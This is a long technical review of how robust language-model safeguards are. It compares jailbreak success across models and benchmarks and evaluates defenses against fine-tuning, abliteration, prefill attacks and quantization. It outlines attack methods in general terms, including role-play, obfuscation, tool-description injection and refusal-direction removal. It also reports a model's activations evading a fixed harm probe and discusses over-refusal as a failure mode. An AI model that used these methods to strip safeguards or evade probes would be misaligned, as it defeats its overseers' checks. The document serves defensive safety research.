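Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The test item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which safe and unsafe responses are equally likely. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of a safe response changes around that point. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with an ability of 1 responds safely 88 percent of the time and a model with an ability of −1 only 12 percent. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, so the item separates the two models much less.

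If each model has a single θ, the formula predicts that the model with the higher θ should do better on every item with positive discrimination, however hard the item is. It would therefore be evidence against a single trait if one model beat another under one attack but lost to it under a second, by more than chance would explain.

The results of Fang and colleagues include at least one case where the ranking of two models reverses between attacks. GPT-OSS-120B is more robust than GPT-5.1 on average, and it withstood every attempt with an obfuscation attack that broke GPT-5.1 94 percent of the time. But GPT-5.1 did better under another attack, which broke GPT-OSS-120B 82 percent of the time. That attack is one of five that sample many versions of a prompt and keep the best. The five attacks' success rates against GPT-5.1 averaged 50.9 percent, so they add up to about 255. Two of them were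 94 and 90, which leaves at most 71 for this attack, and less if either of the other two ever worked.

A second reversal in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because two variants of one attack greatly raise GPT-5.1's average. The same five sampling attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.1 than against the much older GPT-4 (50.9 percent against 45.0), while attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's replies succeeded far less often (26.8 percent against 71.5). The two variants succeeded against GPT-5.1 94 and 90 percent of the time. Without them, its average over the remaining sampling attacks would be about 24 percent.

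The form of the request also mattered. Attacks that express it in a formal structure, such as code, succeeded 65.2 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1 percent against GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured input well, which may make them vulnerable to these attacks. This is a guess, and only three of the 30 attacks are of this kind.

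The choice of attacks also favors some models. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that Fang and colleagues set out to reproduce was on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Researchers publish attacks that work, so this selection partly explains why models from that period consistently do poorly.

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tried fewer attacks on ten commercial models and also found that the models' rankings were only partly consistent across attacks. The researchers, who work for the security vendor Enkrypt AI, asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median success rate was 33.8 percent for direct requests, 51.5 percent for requests with scrambled or encoded text, and 86.0 percent for requests inside a nested role-play. Claude Opus 4 was always the most resistant, with success rates between 2 and 28 percent, and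 Mistral Small was always the least, with rates between 89 and 96 percent.

For the models in the middle, compliance with direct requests was a poor predictor of compliance under role-play. Llama 4 Maverick complied with 17 percent of direct requests and GPT-4.1 with 27 percent, but under role-play the rates were 86 and 84 percent. The correlation over all ten models could still be high, because Claude and Mistral are so far apart. The role-play attack is also among the 30 that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, and it never worked on the newer GPT-5.1. Perhaps OpenAI trained the model to recognize that particular attack, in which case this result would not be a sign that it resists others.

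Newer models have lower rates, but the differences between them still depend on the attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges agreed that the answer was harmful. An attack that searches through many revisions of a prompt succeeded 8.52 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02 percent against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75 percent against Fable 5.1. For a single persuasive message, the figures were 3.00, 0.42 and 7.63 percent. The models rank in the same order under both attacks, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 grows from 0.23 percentage points under the search attack to 4.63 under the single message.

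All these rates depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the average success rate of eight attacks on three models was 20.0, 26.8 or 68.3 percent, depending on the judging procedure. The attack with the highest success rate under one procedure, 52.7 percent, succeeded only 6.7 percent of the time under another. The overall order of the models did not reverse. Comparisons between models may therefore depend less on the judge than comparisons between attacks do, though three models are too few to prove much.

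### Benchmarks of harmful requests

Much larger data sets exist for harmful requests made without any attempt to get around the safeguards. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately and used the resulting abilities in their factor analysis.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported three factors, but the third is doubtful. Two factors explained 69 percent of the variance, and the third added only eight percentage points. One version of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two, and they say they can't cleanly decide between these results. They also fitted all the items at once, without first grouping them by benchmark, and again found that one ability was clearly too few.

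*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the results of 156 models on ten capability tests. A single factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping only one. That compares with the 47 percent explained by a single safety factor. The size of the gap is inexact because both percentages depend on which tests the analysts include, but it still makes a general safety ability much less plausible than a general capability.

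The names that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give their factors need some caution, because the factors may reflect how answers were scored as well as how the models behaved. Language models judged the answers in all four benchmarks behind "refusal strictness", while programs that look for set phrases scored both benchmarks behind "contextual harm". The two behind "truthfulness" used a classifier and a measure of text similarity. AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful requests, is one of the "contextual harm" benchmarks, though one would expect to find it with the other refusal tests.

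Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models alike. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings. Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers judged by a language model, tended to agree more than benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing. In a regression on both kinds of similarity, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they defined format only by whether the judge was a language model, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer made agreement more likely.

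Their main result is that benchmarks sharing a safety label rank models less similarly than benchmarks sharing a capability label. Two benchmarks labeled "reasoning" usually produce similar rankings, but pairs labeled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" are often only weakly correlated, and some are negatively correlated.

Desai and colleagues checked this on individual items. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers, and predicted them using either one ability per model for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the fitted model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

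| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both labeled "refusal" | 0.021 |
| One "refusal", one "over-refusal" | 0.062 |

Refusal benchmarks are thus more consistent than safety benchmarks as a whole, which include tests of privacy and social bias. The 0.032 partly reflects those other tests, so it does not measure jailbreak resistance alone.

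The strongest evidence for a single trait comes from within one benchmark. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 315 harmful requests in ten languages, ten times each. They used factor analysis to test whether models that refuse one request also tend to refuse the others. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the leading factor captures, was 7.37 times the second. Their rule of thumb is that a ratio above 3 indicates a single dominant factor. For a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

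A test that samples only one answer to each request can make one trait look like many. In a simulation where a single trait underlay all the answers, the first principal component explained only 24 percent of the variance when each model answered each request once, but 73 percent with ten answers per request.

But the 61 "model configurations" are only 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, and the settings barely changed a model's estimated ability. Sixteen of the 61 configurations are versions of Grok, with failure rates of up to 28.1 percent, while no other family went above 11.8 percent. One family that does badly on nearly everything can produce a strong first factor largely by itself. Zhang and colleagues refitted their main model to the 16 base models and got almost the same ranking. This supports the ranking but doesn't test the number of factors. They also infer that models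 refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, but correlations alone can't show that.

Their own data also show that the effect of translating a request, a simple kind of prompt attack, depended on who made the model. Grok models were most likely to fail in English, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A single factor can therefore account for most of the differences between requests without explaining the effect of changing how they are phrased.

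### Why the studies disagree

These findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. Requests in a single benchmark usually have the same authors, style and judge, so it isn't surprising that models rank similarly on all of them. Benchmarks differ from one another in all three respects. Attack methods change the presentation of a request but not its substance.

| Study | Models | What it compares | Agreement |
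|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | requests in one benchmark | one dominant factor |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | eight benchmarks | two or three factors |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks | often weak within safety labels |
| Fang and colleagues | 10 | 30 attacks | some models change places |
| Che and colleagues | 65 versions of one model | five prompt attacks | correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 |

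In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested how far results on plain requests carry over to attacks by putting 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then in eleven kinds of jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent overall, and by about 21 percentage points in the three models with at most 31 billion parameters. If the overall figure is a plain average over models, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly no change. Maple and colleagues describe baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as "related but separate system properties", because two models with the same score on plain requests can differ greatly in how easily a jailbreak gets past their safeguards.

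One of the eight benchmarks in the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues disguises its requests in unusual writing styles. This benchmark grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so resistance to a change of style may be close to ordinary refusal. None of the eight benchmarks includes more elaborate attacks, so the analysis can't show whether the same is true of them.

The high correlations in the last row of the table probably owe much to the models' common ancestry. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, distinguished how often a model breaks from which prompts break it. They started with 75 small models that another project had pretrained (the long first phase of training, on general text) on 25 data sets, with three runs per data set that differed only in random seed. They gave each model the same safety training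 twice, shuffling the examples differently, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated the prompts' success rates between pairs of models.

Two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 after a correction for noise. Models from different runs correlated at 0.811 if they were trained on the same data and at 0.779 if they were not. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in 27 percent of pairs that shared only their data. The choice of data did, however, account for about half of the variance in how often a model broke.

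These correlations compare two models across prompts, whereas those of Che and colleagues compare two attacks across models, so the numbers aren't comparable. But one result helps to explain the other. If all versions of a model have the same weak spots and differ only in overall resistance, every attack will do better on the less resistant versions, and the attacks' results will correlate highly. Models from separate pretraining runs also differ in where their weak spots are, which lowers the correlations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Che and colleagues used eight different unlearning methods and Chang and colleagues gave all their models the same safety training.

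Even 0.779 is a high correlation, but it is weak evidence for a common trait. Nearly every model refuses the bluntest requests and gives in to the strongest templates, which raises the correlation between any two models. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract the effects of each template and request. The difference in correlation between pairs of models from the same pretraining run and pairs that shared only the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

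### Models that refuse too much

A model can also resist every attack for a bad reason. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse half of all requests at random. An attack that used to succeed 80 percent of the time now succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one that succeeded 20 percent of the time now succeeds 10 percent of the time. If a model refuses a share q of everything, then for every attack

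new attack success rate = (1 − q) × old attack success rate

If the models in a study differed only in q, their results on all the attacks would correlate perfectly. Factor analysis would then find a single robustness trait, even though no model was better than another at recognizing harm.

Real models show some of this. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, correlates negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The three pairwise correlations average (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3, or −0.18, so the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard raises the average to 0.78, because all three benchmarks largely measure how readily a model refuses.

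Desai and colleagues found the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal. Using separate abilities for the two gave a gain of 0.062, the largest for any pairing of labels, but this doesn't establish that they are separate traits. A single ability with positive discrimination can't raise the score on one test and lower it on another, so the gain would be large even if one tendency to refuse explained both scores.

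Over-refusal doesn't explain all the agreement between refusal tests. Calculated from the three published figures, the partial correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is still about 0.79 after adjusting for OR-Bench-Hard. Models seem to differ in how well they recognize plain harmful requests, as well as in how cautious they are.

A model that refuses many harmless requests may still comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.70 percent of harmless requests and complied with 11.70 percent of harmful ones. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.40, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the strong relation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The two studies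 used different models and measures. Several of the 21 models almost never complied with a harmful request, which left little variation to correlate, whereas the ability scale in item response theory magnifies differences near the extremes.

Defenses that developers add to a finished model can also raise over-refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the increase depended on the combination of defense and model, and that filters with fixed rules were the most likely to block safe requests. Benchmarks can mistakenly reward such filters, because some of the requests a model gets credit for refusing are harmless. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the 315 requests in their main data set, it judged 45 of them benign or mostly harmless, including a question about protecting a credit card from criminals.

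*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that use tools on 245 tasks, each containing one of 20 types of attack, such as a hidden instruction in a tool's description. Models that completed more of their tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. This may be partly because models that follow instructions well are also more likely to follow an attacker's, but incompetent agents can also look safe on this benchmark, as they can on AgentHarm.

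Over-refusal might also explain why three of the five larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompt and errors by the judge among the possible reasons. Another possible reason is that a developer has trained the model to recognize the form of a jailbreak and reject it whatever it contains. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A more direct check would be to put harmless requests into the same jailbreaks. A model that refuses those too is reacting to the form of the jailbreak, and a new form may get past it.

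## Defences against fine-tuning or steering, tested against the other

To test whether resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to steering are related, researchers can harden a model against fine-tuning, then steer both the original and the hardened copy. If the hardened copy also resists steering better, the two kinds of robustness probably have something in common. Testing one defence at a time like this is closer to an experiment than comparing finished models, which doesn't show why some of them resist several attacks, since a careful developer may have built several defences.

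Testing a fine-tuning defence against steering can mislead. If the defence barely works against fine-tuning, its failure against steering doesn't show whether resistance to one carries over to the other. A steering attack that breaks every model completely can hide a real improvement. A defence may also make a model look safe by damaging it, as TAR did to the Llama models that Che and colleagues attacked.

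### How the defenses work

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest.

TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, works in rounds. In each one, the trainer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for a few steps and measures how harmful it has become. The trainer then adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the objective as an average over simulated attacks:

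TAR loss = average of L(attack(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to answer. A second term limits changes to the model's behavior and activations on harmless text. Kuo and colleagues simulated 4 to 16 attack steps per round, but a real attacker can train for much longer.

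SEAM makes harmful training damage the model. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker then takes a small training step of size η toward harmful answers, the loss on harmless text changes by about

−η × (harmful gradient · harmless gradient)

SEAM trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless text point in opposing directions. A fine-tuning step along the harmful gradient then raises the loss on harmless text, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and makes harmful answers less likely. Abliteration doesn't cause this damage because it takes no step along the harmful gradient.

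Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) work on activations. "Circuit breakers" is another name for representation rerouting, which Che and colleagues also tested. It redirects only the activations from harmful text, so a harmful answer tends to break down partway through. LAT looks for a small disturbance δ to the activations that makes the model as likely as possible to comply, and trains the model to refuse despite it:

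minimize over θ the maximum over δ of loss(θ, δ), with a limit on the size of δ

This resembles steering, except that a real attacker can choose a larger disturbance or a different kind.

If fine-tuning and steering exploit the same weakness, a defense trained against either one should work about equally well against both. If they exploit separate weaknesses, TAR should help mainly against fine-tuning and LAT mainly against steering.

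### Fine-tuning at full strength

Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among their 21 models. Their nine attacks were two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, six on harmful data, and an embedding attack, which disturbs activations without changing the weights. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model retained at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B whose score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent, and a model that weakened can give little useful help even if it complies readily.

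All 21 worst-case StrongREJECT scores were above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had similar scores, with averages between 0.82 and 0.85 over the malicious attacks and worst cases between 0.86 and 0.90. On 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was a form of fine-tuning that trains the model to give in to a jailbreak. The embedding attack was comparatively weak on models of this size. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test, one kind of harmful fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

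Post-training, which turns a base language model into an assistant, helped Qwen3 models withstand malicious tampering but didn't help Llama 3 models. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful answers, compared with 0.84 for the base version. Post-trained models also scored lower at the other Qwen3 sizes. In Llama 3, the post-trained models typically scored higher than the base ones, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attributed this to the quality of the harmful answers, since the base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often. A high StrongREJECT score after tampering can therefore partly reflect a more capable model.

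Among the defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 but cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 45 percent to 18. Part of that drop came from answers that didn't give a letter as instructed, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24 percent, so most of the drop was a real loss of ability. The size of TAR's benefit depends on the judge. A second judge put TAR's average over the malicious attacks at 0.41 and the undefended model's at 0.76, although an average can't be compared directly with a worst case.

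A second defense, CRL, extends circuit breakers. It reduced the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data (0.26 compared with 0.35) but did not change the average harm under malicious attacks. The remaining three defenses were circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. All three work on activations, and none noticeably reduced the harm after tampering.

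Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves, each on three models. Four stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two.

### Fine-tuning defenses under abliteration

TAR and SEAM rest on the assumption that an attacker has to train harmful behavior into a model. But a pretrained model already has much of the knowledge this requires, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. Kuo and colleagues tested this by training each defense into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacking with abliteration and with a short, fixed prefill. These are the attack success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

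| Model | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM made the model safer when nobody attacked it, but abliteration removed most of that benefit. TAR held up much better. In the table, a request counts as answered if any of 96 versions of the abliteration succeeded on it. The contrast is even sharper when the attacker gets only one try. When Kuo and colleagues used other requests to choose a single version in advance, that version succeeded 58 percent of the time against SEAM and 6 percent against TAR.

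TAR thus seems to be a fine-tuning defense that carries over to steering, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In another experiment in the same study, with the same base model and benchmark, TAR lowered abliteration's success rate from 99 to 83 percent, a drop of 16 points instead of 59. On the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, the drop was 17 points. TAR also cut Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 68 to 47 percent, nearly half of its margin over random guessing. Some of the defended model's resistance may therefore be an inability to write a harmful answer.

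Kuo and colleagues also built a defense against abliteration, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates the attack during training. At each step it abliterates a copy of the model at the layer where doing so makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the original so that the abliterated copy is less likely to give them. The experiment with the higher success rates included ART and also tested each model against fine-tuning, again on BeaverTails.

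| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

SEAM barely resisted fine-tuning in this experiment, so its failure under abliteration is weak evidence that resistance to one does not carry over to the other. Vaccine, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and TAR both clearly reduced the success of fine-tuning. They also reduced the success of abliteration, Vaccine by 20 points and TAR by 16. ART cut the success of abliteration by 34 points but left fine-tuning as effective as before, so resistance did not carry over in the opposite direction.

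The correlation between the two columns also depends heavily on which defenses are in the sample. It is 0.78 across the undefended model and the four fine-tuning defenses, but adding the model defended only by ART lowers it to 0.18. Models from developers who worry mainly about fine-tuning could therefore rank in a similar order on both surfaces until someone defends a model against abliteration alone.

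Adding ART to TAR gave the best protection against fine-tuning and lowered abliteration's success rate from 83 to 67 percent, about the same as with ART alone. On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered that rate from 93 to 49 percent on the undefended model, from 80 to 64 percent with SEAM and from 76 to 55 percent with TAR. ART also raised the undefended Gemma model's refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11 percent, but lowered them from 13.5 to 5 percent with TAR. In every case, abliteration still succeeded far more often than a plain request did.

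### Abliteration defenses under fine-tuning

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested the reverse: whether models hardened against abliteration also resist fine-tuning. Their own defense, INSEP, makes the refusal direction hard to find. An attacker usually estimates this direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. INSEP trains the model to reduce

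separability = (difference between the two averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

measured along that direction. Other parts of the training preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap between the averages shrank from 5.4 standard deviations to about 0.1, so subtracting the averages no longer gave the attacker a useful direction.

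Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses on eight models, using four kinds of abliteration and a prefill attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective abliteration attack had a StrongREJECT harm score of 0.85 against the undefended model and 0.17 against INSEP, as rated by a trained judge. They left fine-tuning out of this comparison because 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning did not distinguish between the defenses in a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B.

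| Defense | Fine-tuning | Worst abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

Under fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four of the seven did slightly worse. Under abliteration, the scores spanned a range of 0.83. That range is somewhat inflated because it includes the undefended model and a LAT model that refused everything, even harmless requests. Without those two, the range is 0.65, still far wider than under fine-tuning.

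This test can't establish whether resistance to abliteration and resistance to fine-tuning are related, because the fine-tuning scores hit a ceiling. Suppose an attacker needs 20 training steps to break the undefended model and 40 to break INSEP. After 100 steps both models have failed, and their scores look the same as they would if INSEP had made no difference. The correlation between the two columns also changes sign, from −0.20 to +0.16, when the LAT model is left out.

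The test is much better evidence against the level claim. INSEP kept the harm score at 0.146 under the worst abliteration attack, but a short fine-tuning run raised it to 0.717. The low score under abliteration is therefore no evidence that the model can withstand fine-tuning.

A weaker attack would leave more room for the models to differ. Hossain and colleagues used one with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data, and tuned two defenses against it. Booster, which is meant to limit how much a model learns from harmful training, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced the base Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A variant of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. A common form of harmful fine-tuning, run at full strength, raised all these defended models to at least 0.82, and the differences disappeared. Abliterating the models from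 the weaker test would test the ranking claim far better than the 100-step comparison does. Counting how many steps each model withstands would also work.

### Defenses that helped on more than one surface

Abliteration makes it easier to see whether defenses designed for other attacks carry over. Averaged over the eight models of Brugere and colleagues, an automated search for the best abliteration scored 0.82 without a defense, 0.65 with Booster, 0.57 with circuit breakers and 0.51 with LAT. Some of this drop comes from damage to the models. On Llama-3.2-1B, the LAT model refused about 87 percent of harmless requests, and with Booster, one of the eight models produced coherent text only about a tenth of the time. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defense with its published default settings, which may suit some models badly.

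The results for LAT on Qwen2.5-7B are more informative, because that model still worked reasonably well. LAT cut the harm score under prefill from 0.101 to 0.002. It helped somewhat against basic abliteration (0.61 with LAT, 0.80 without) but not against the automated search (0.86 with LAT, 0.85 without). A defense can therefore help against one form of abliteration and fail against another, so even "resistance to steering" may be too broad a term for a hardened model.

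Training against prefills seems to have helped against abliteration. Brugere and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B without INSEP's separability term. They trained it only to reproduce its original refusals and harmless answers and to keep refusing after a prefill. This training doesn't involve the refusal direction, but it lowered basic abliteration's score from 0.80 to 0.43 and the automated search's from 0.85 to 0.38. However, an attack that removes several directions at once became more successful, with its score rising from 0.20 to 0.45. Removing only the prefill training from the full version of INSEP raised basic abliteration's score from 0.05 to 0.27. Prefill training therefore contributes to the protection but can't replace the rest of the method.

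The wording of refusals may matter as well. Safety training data often begins refusals in the same way, for instance with "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that such repetition concentrates the effects of training along one direction, which an attacker can then remove. A quantity called stable rank measures roughly how many directions a set of changes uses. For the opening tokens of the refusals, it reduces to

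stable rank = 1 ÷ (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

If every refusal starts with the same token, the stable rank is 1. With 16 equally common openings it is 16.

To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different refusal openings. Training stopped once each copy refused at least 60 percent of the time, so that all the copies started from a similar level. Removing the refusal direction then eliminated fewer refusals in the copies with more varied openings. This simple change to the training text helped against steering, but the experiment doesn't show that a defense against fine-tuning would also help. The evidence also comes from one small model and harmless questions. Labunets didn't cover attacks that remove several directions, and considers varied refusals unlikely to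 be a complete defense.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a defense that trains a model against a probe instead of on refusals. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations to detect harmful answers. The researchers started with two models that readily complied with harmful requests, one of them a Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction they had removed. During training, the model wrote answers, the probe scored the activations behind them, and the weights changed to move those activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The researchers had to keep refitting the probe as the model changed, because when they left it fixed, the activations crossed the boundary while the answers stayed harmful.

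The best Llama version had a StrongREJECT score of 0.05 on direct requests and 0.07 under a prefill attack. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which does refuse, scored 0.09 and 0.59. Abliteration changed the scores of the probe-trained models by between −0.03 and +0.07. The training simulated neither prefilling nor abliteration, so the resistance to both generalized. The study also reports low scores under GCG, a prompt attack, but these are hard to interpret because GCG made the compliant starting model less harmful, lowering its score from 0.76 to 0.34.

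The trained models may have resisted abliteration simply because they had few refusals for it to remove. At most 1 percent of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. More often, the models reinterpreted the request or produced broken text. For example, one model asked for a bomb tutorial gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Such responses make the models safer on this measure, but a developer would probably prefer a clear refusal.

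The attacks also weren't designed with this defense in mind. An attacker who knew about it could look for whatever direction the model now uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a direction may exist, since new probes could still separate harmful from harmless answers in the trained models about as well as before. But finding it might not help the attacker, because when Brugere and colleagues removed a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in an INSEP model, the harm score was only 0.036.

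## What quantization does to safeguards

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, usually only to save memory, whereas fine-tuning and abliteration change a model in a direction someone has chosen. Quantization therefore tests whether safeguards survive changes that aren't aimed at them.

### How rounding can flip a refusal

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the simplest version. A program takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value among them and computes

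step = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. It then replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of the step. The computer has to store only which multiple it was (at 4 bits, a whole number from −8 to 7) and one step size for the whole block.

For example, a block might contain the four weights −0.80, 0.23, −0.34 and 0.07. At 4 bits the step is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.1, so the weights round to −0.8, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. At 8 bits the step is 0.80 ÷ 128 = 0.00625, and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.0025.

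Suppose these weights determine whether the model opens its answer with a refusal. The model multiplies each weight by an activation, adds the products and refuses if the total is positive. One request produces the activations 1, 3, −1 and −2. At full precision the total is −0.80 + 0.69 + 0.34 − 0.14 = 0.09, so the model narrowly refuses. With the 4-bit weights the total is −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.10, and the model complies. With the 8-bit weights it is still about 0.09. A second request differs only in its first activation, which is −3. Its total also falls by 0.19 at 4 bits, from 3.29 to 3.10, so the model still refuses.

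Quantization rounds a model's weights, which shifts every answer slightly but reverses only close decisions. Reversing a refusal matters more than reversing most other words because a model tends to continue as it began, which is why prefill attacks work. Average test scores can therefore hold steady while a few borderline refusals turn into full answers.

More elaborate methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights, so that its behavior on that text changes as little as possible. The samples are usually general text such as encyclopedia articles, so these methods don't specifically protect refusals.

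### One small model at four precisions

Agnihotri and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions, one made with AWQ and one in the simpler INT4 format. They used 300 items from each of four tests and had a language model judge the answers.

| Share of items | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with a deceptive request | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
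| Complied with an unsafe request | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| Followed explicit instructions | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| Satisfied an ordinary user's request | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |

How many of these differences are larger than chance would produce? For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n items, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

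For deceptive requests at INT4, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the rise of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about two. The changes in compliance with unsafe requests are below that threshold, with a rise of 4.3 points (1.4 standard errors) for INT4 and a fall of 3.7 points (1.3 standard errors) for AWQ. But the two 4-bit versions differ by 8 points, or 2.8 standard errors. So for unsafe requests, there is stronger evidence that the rounding method matters than that either method changed the original model's behavior.

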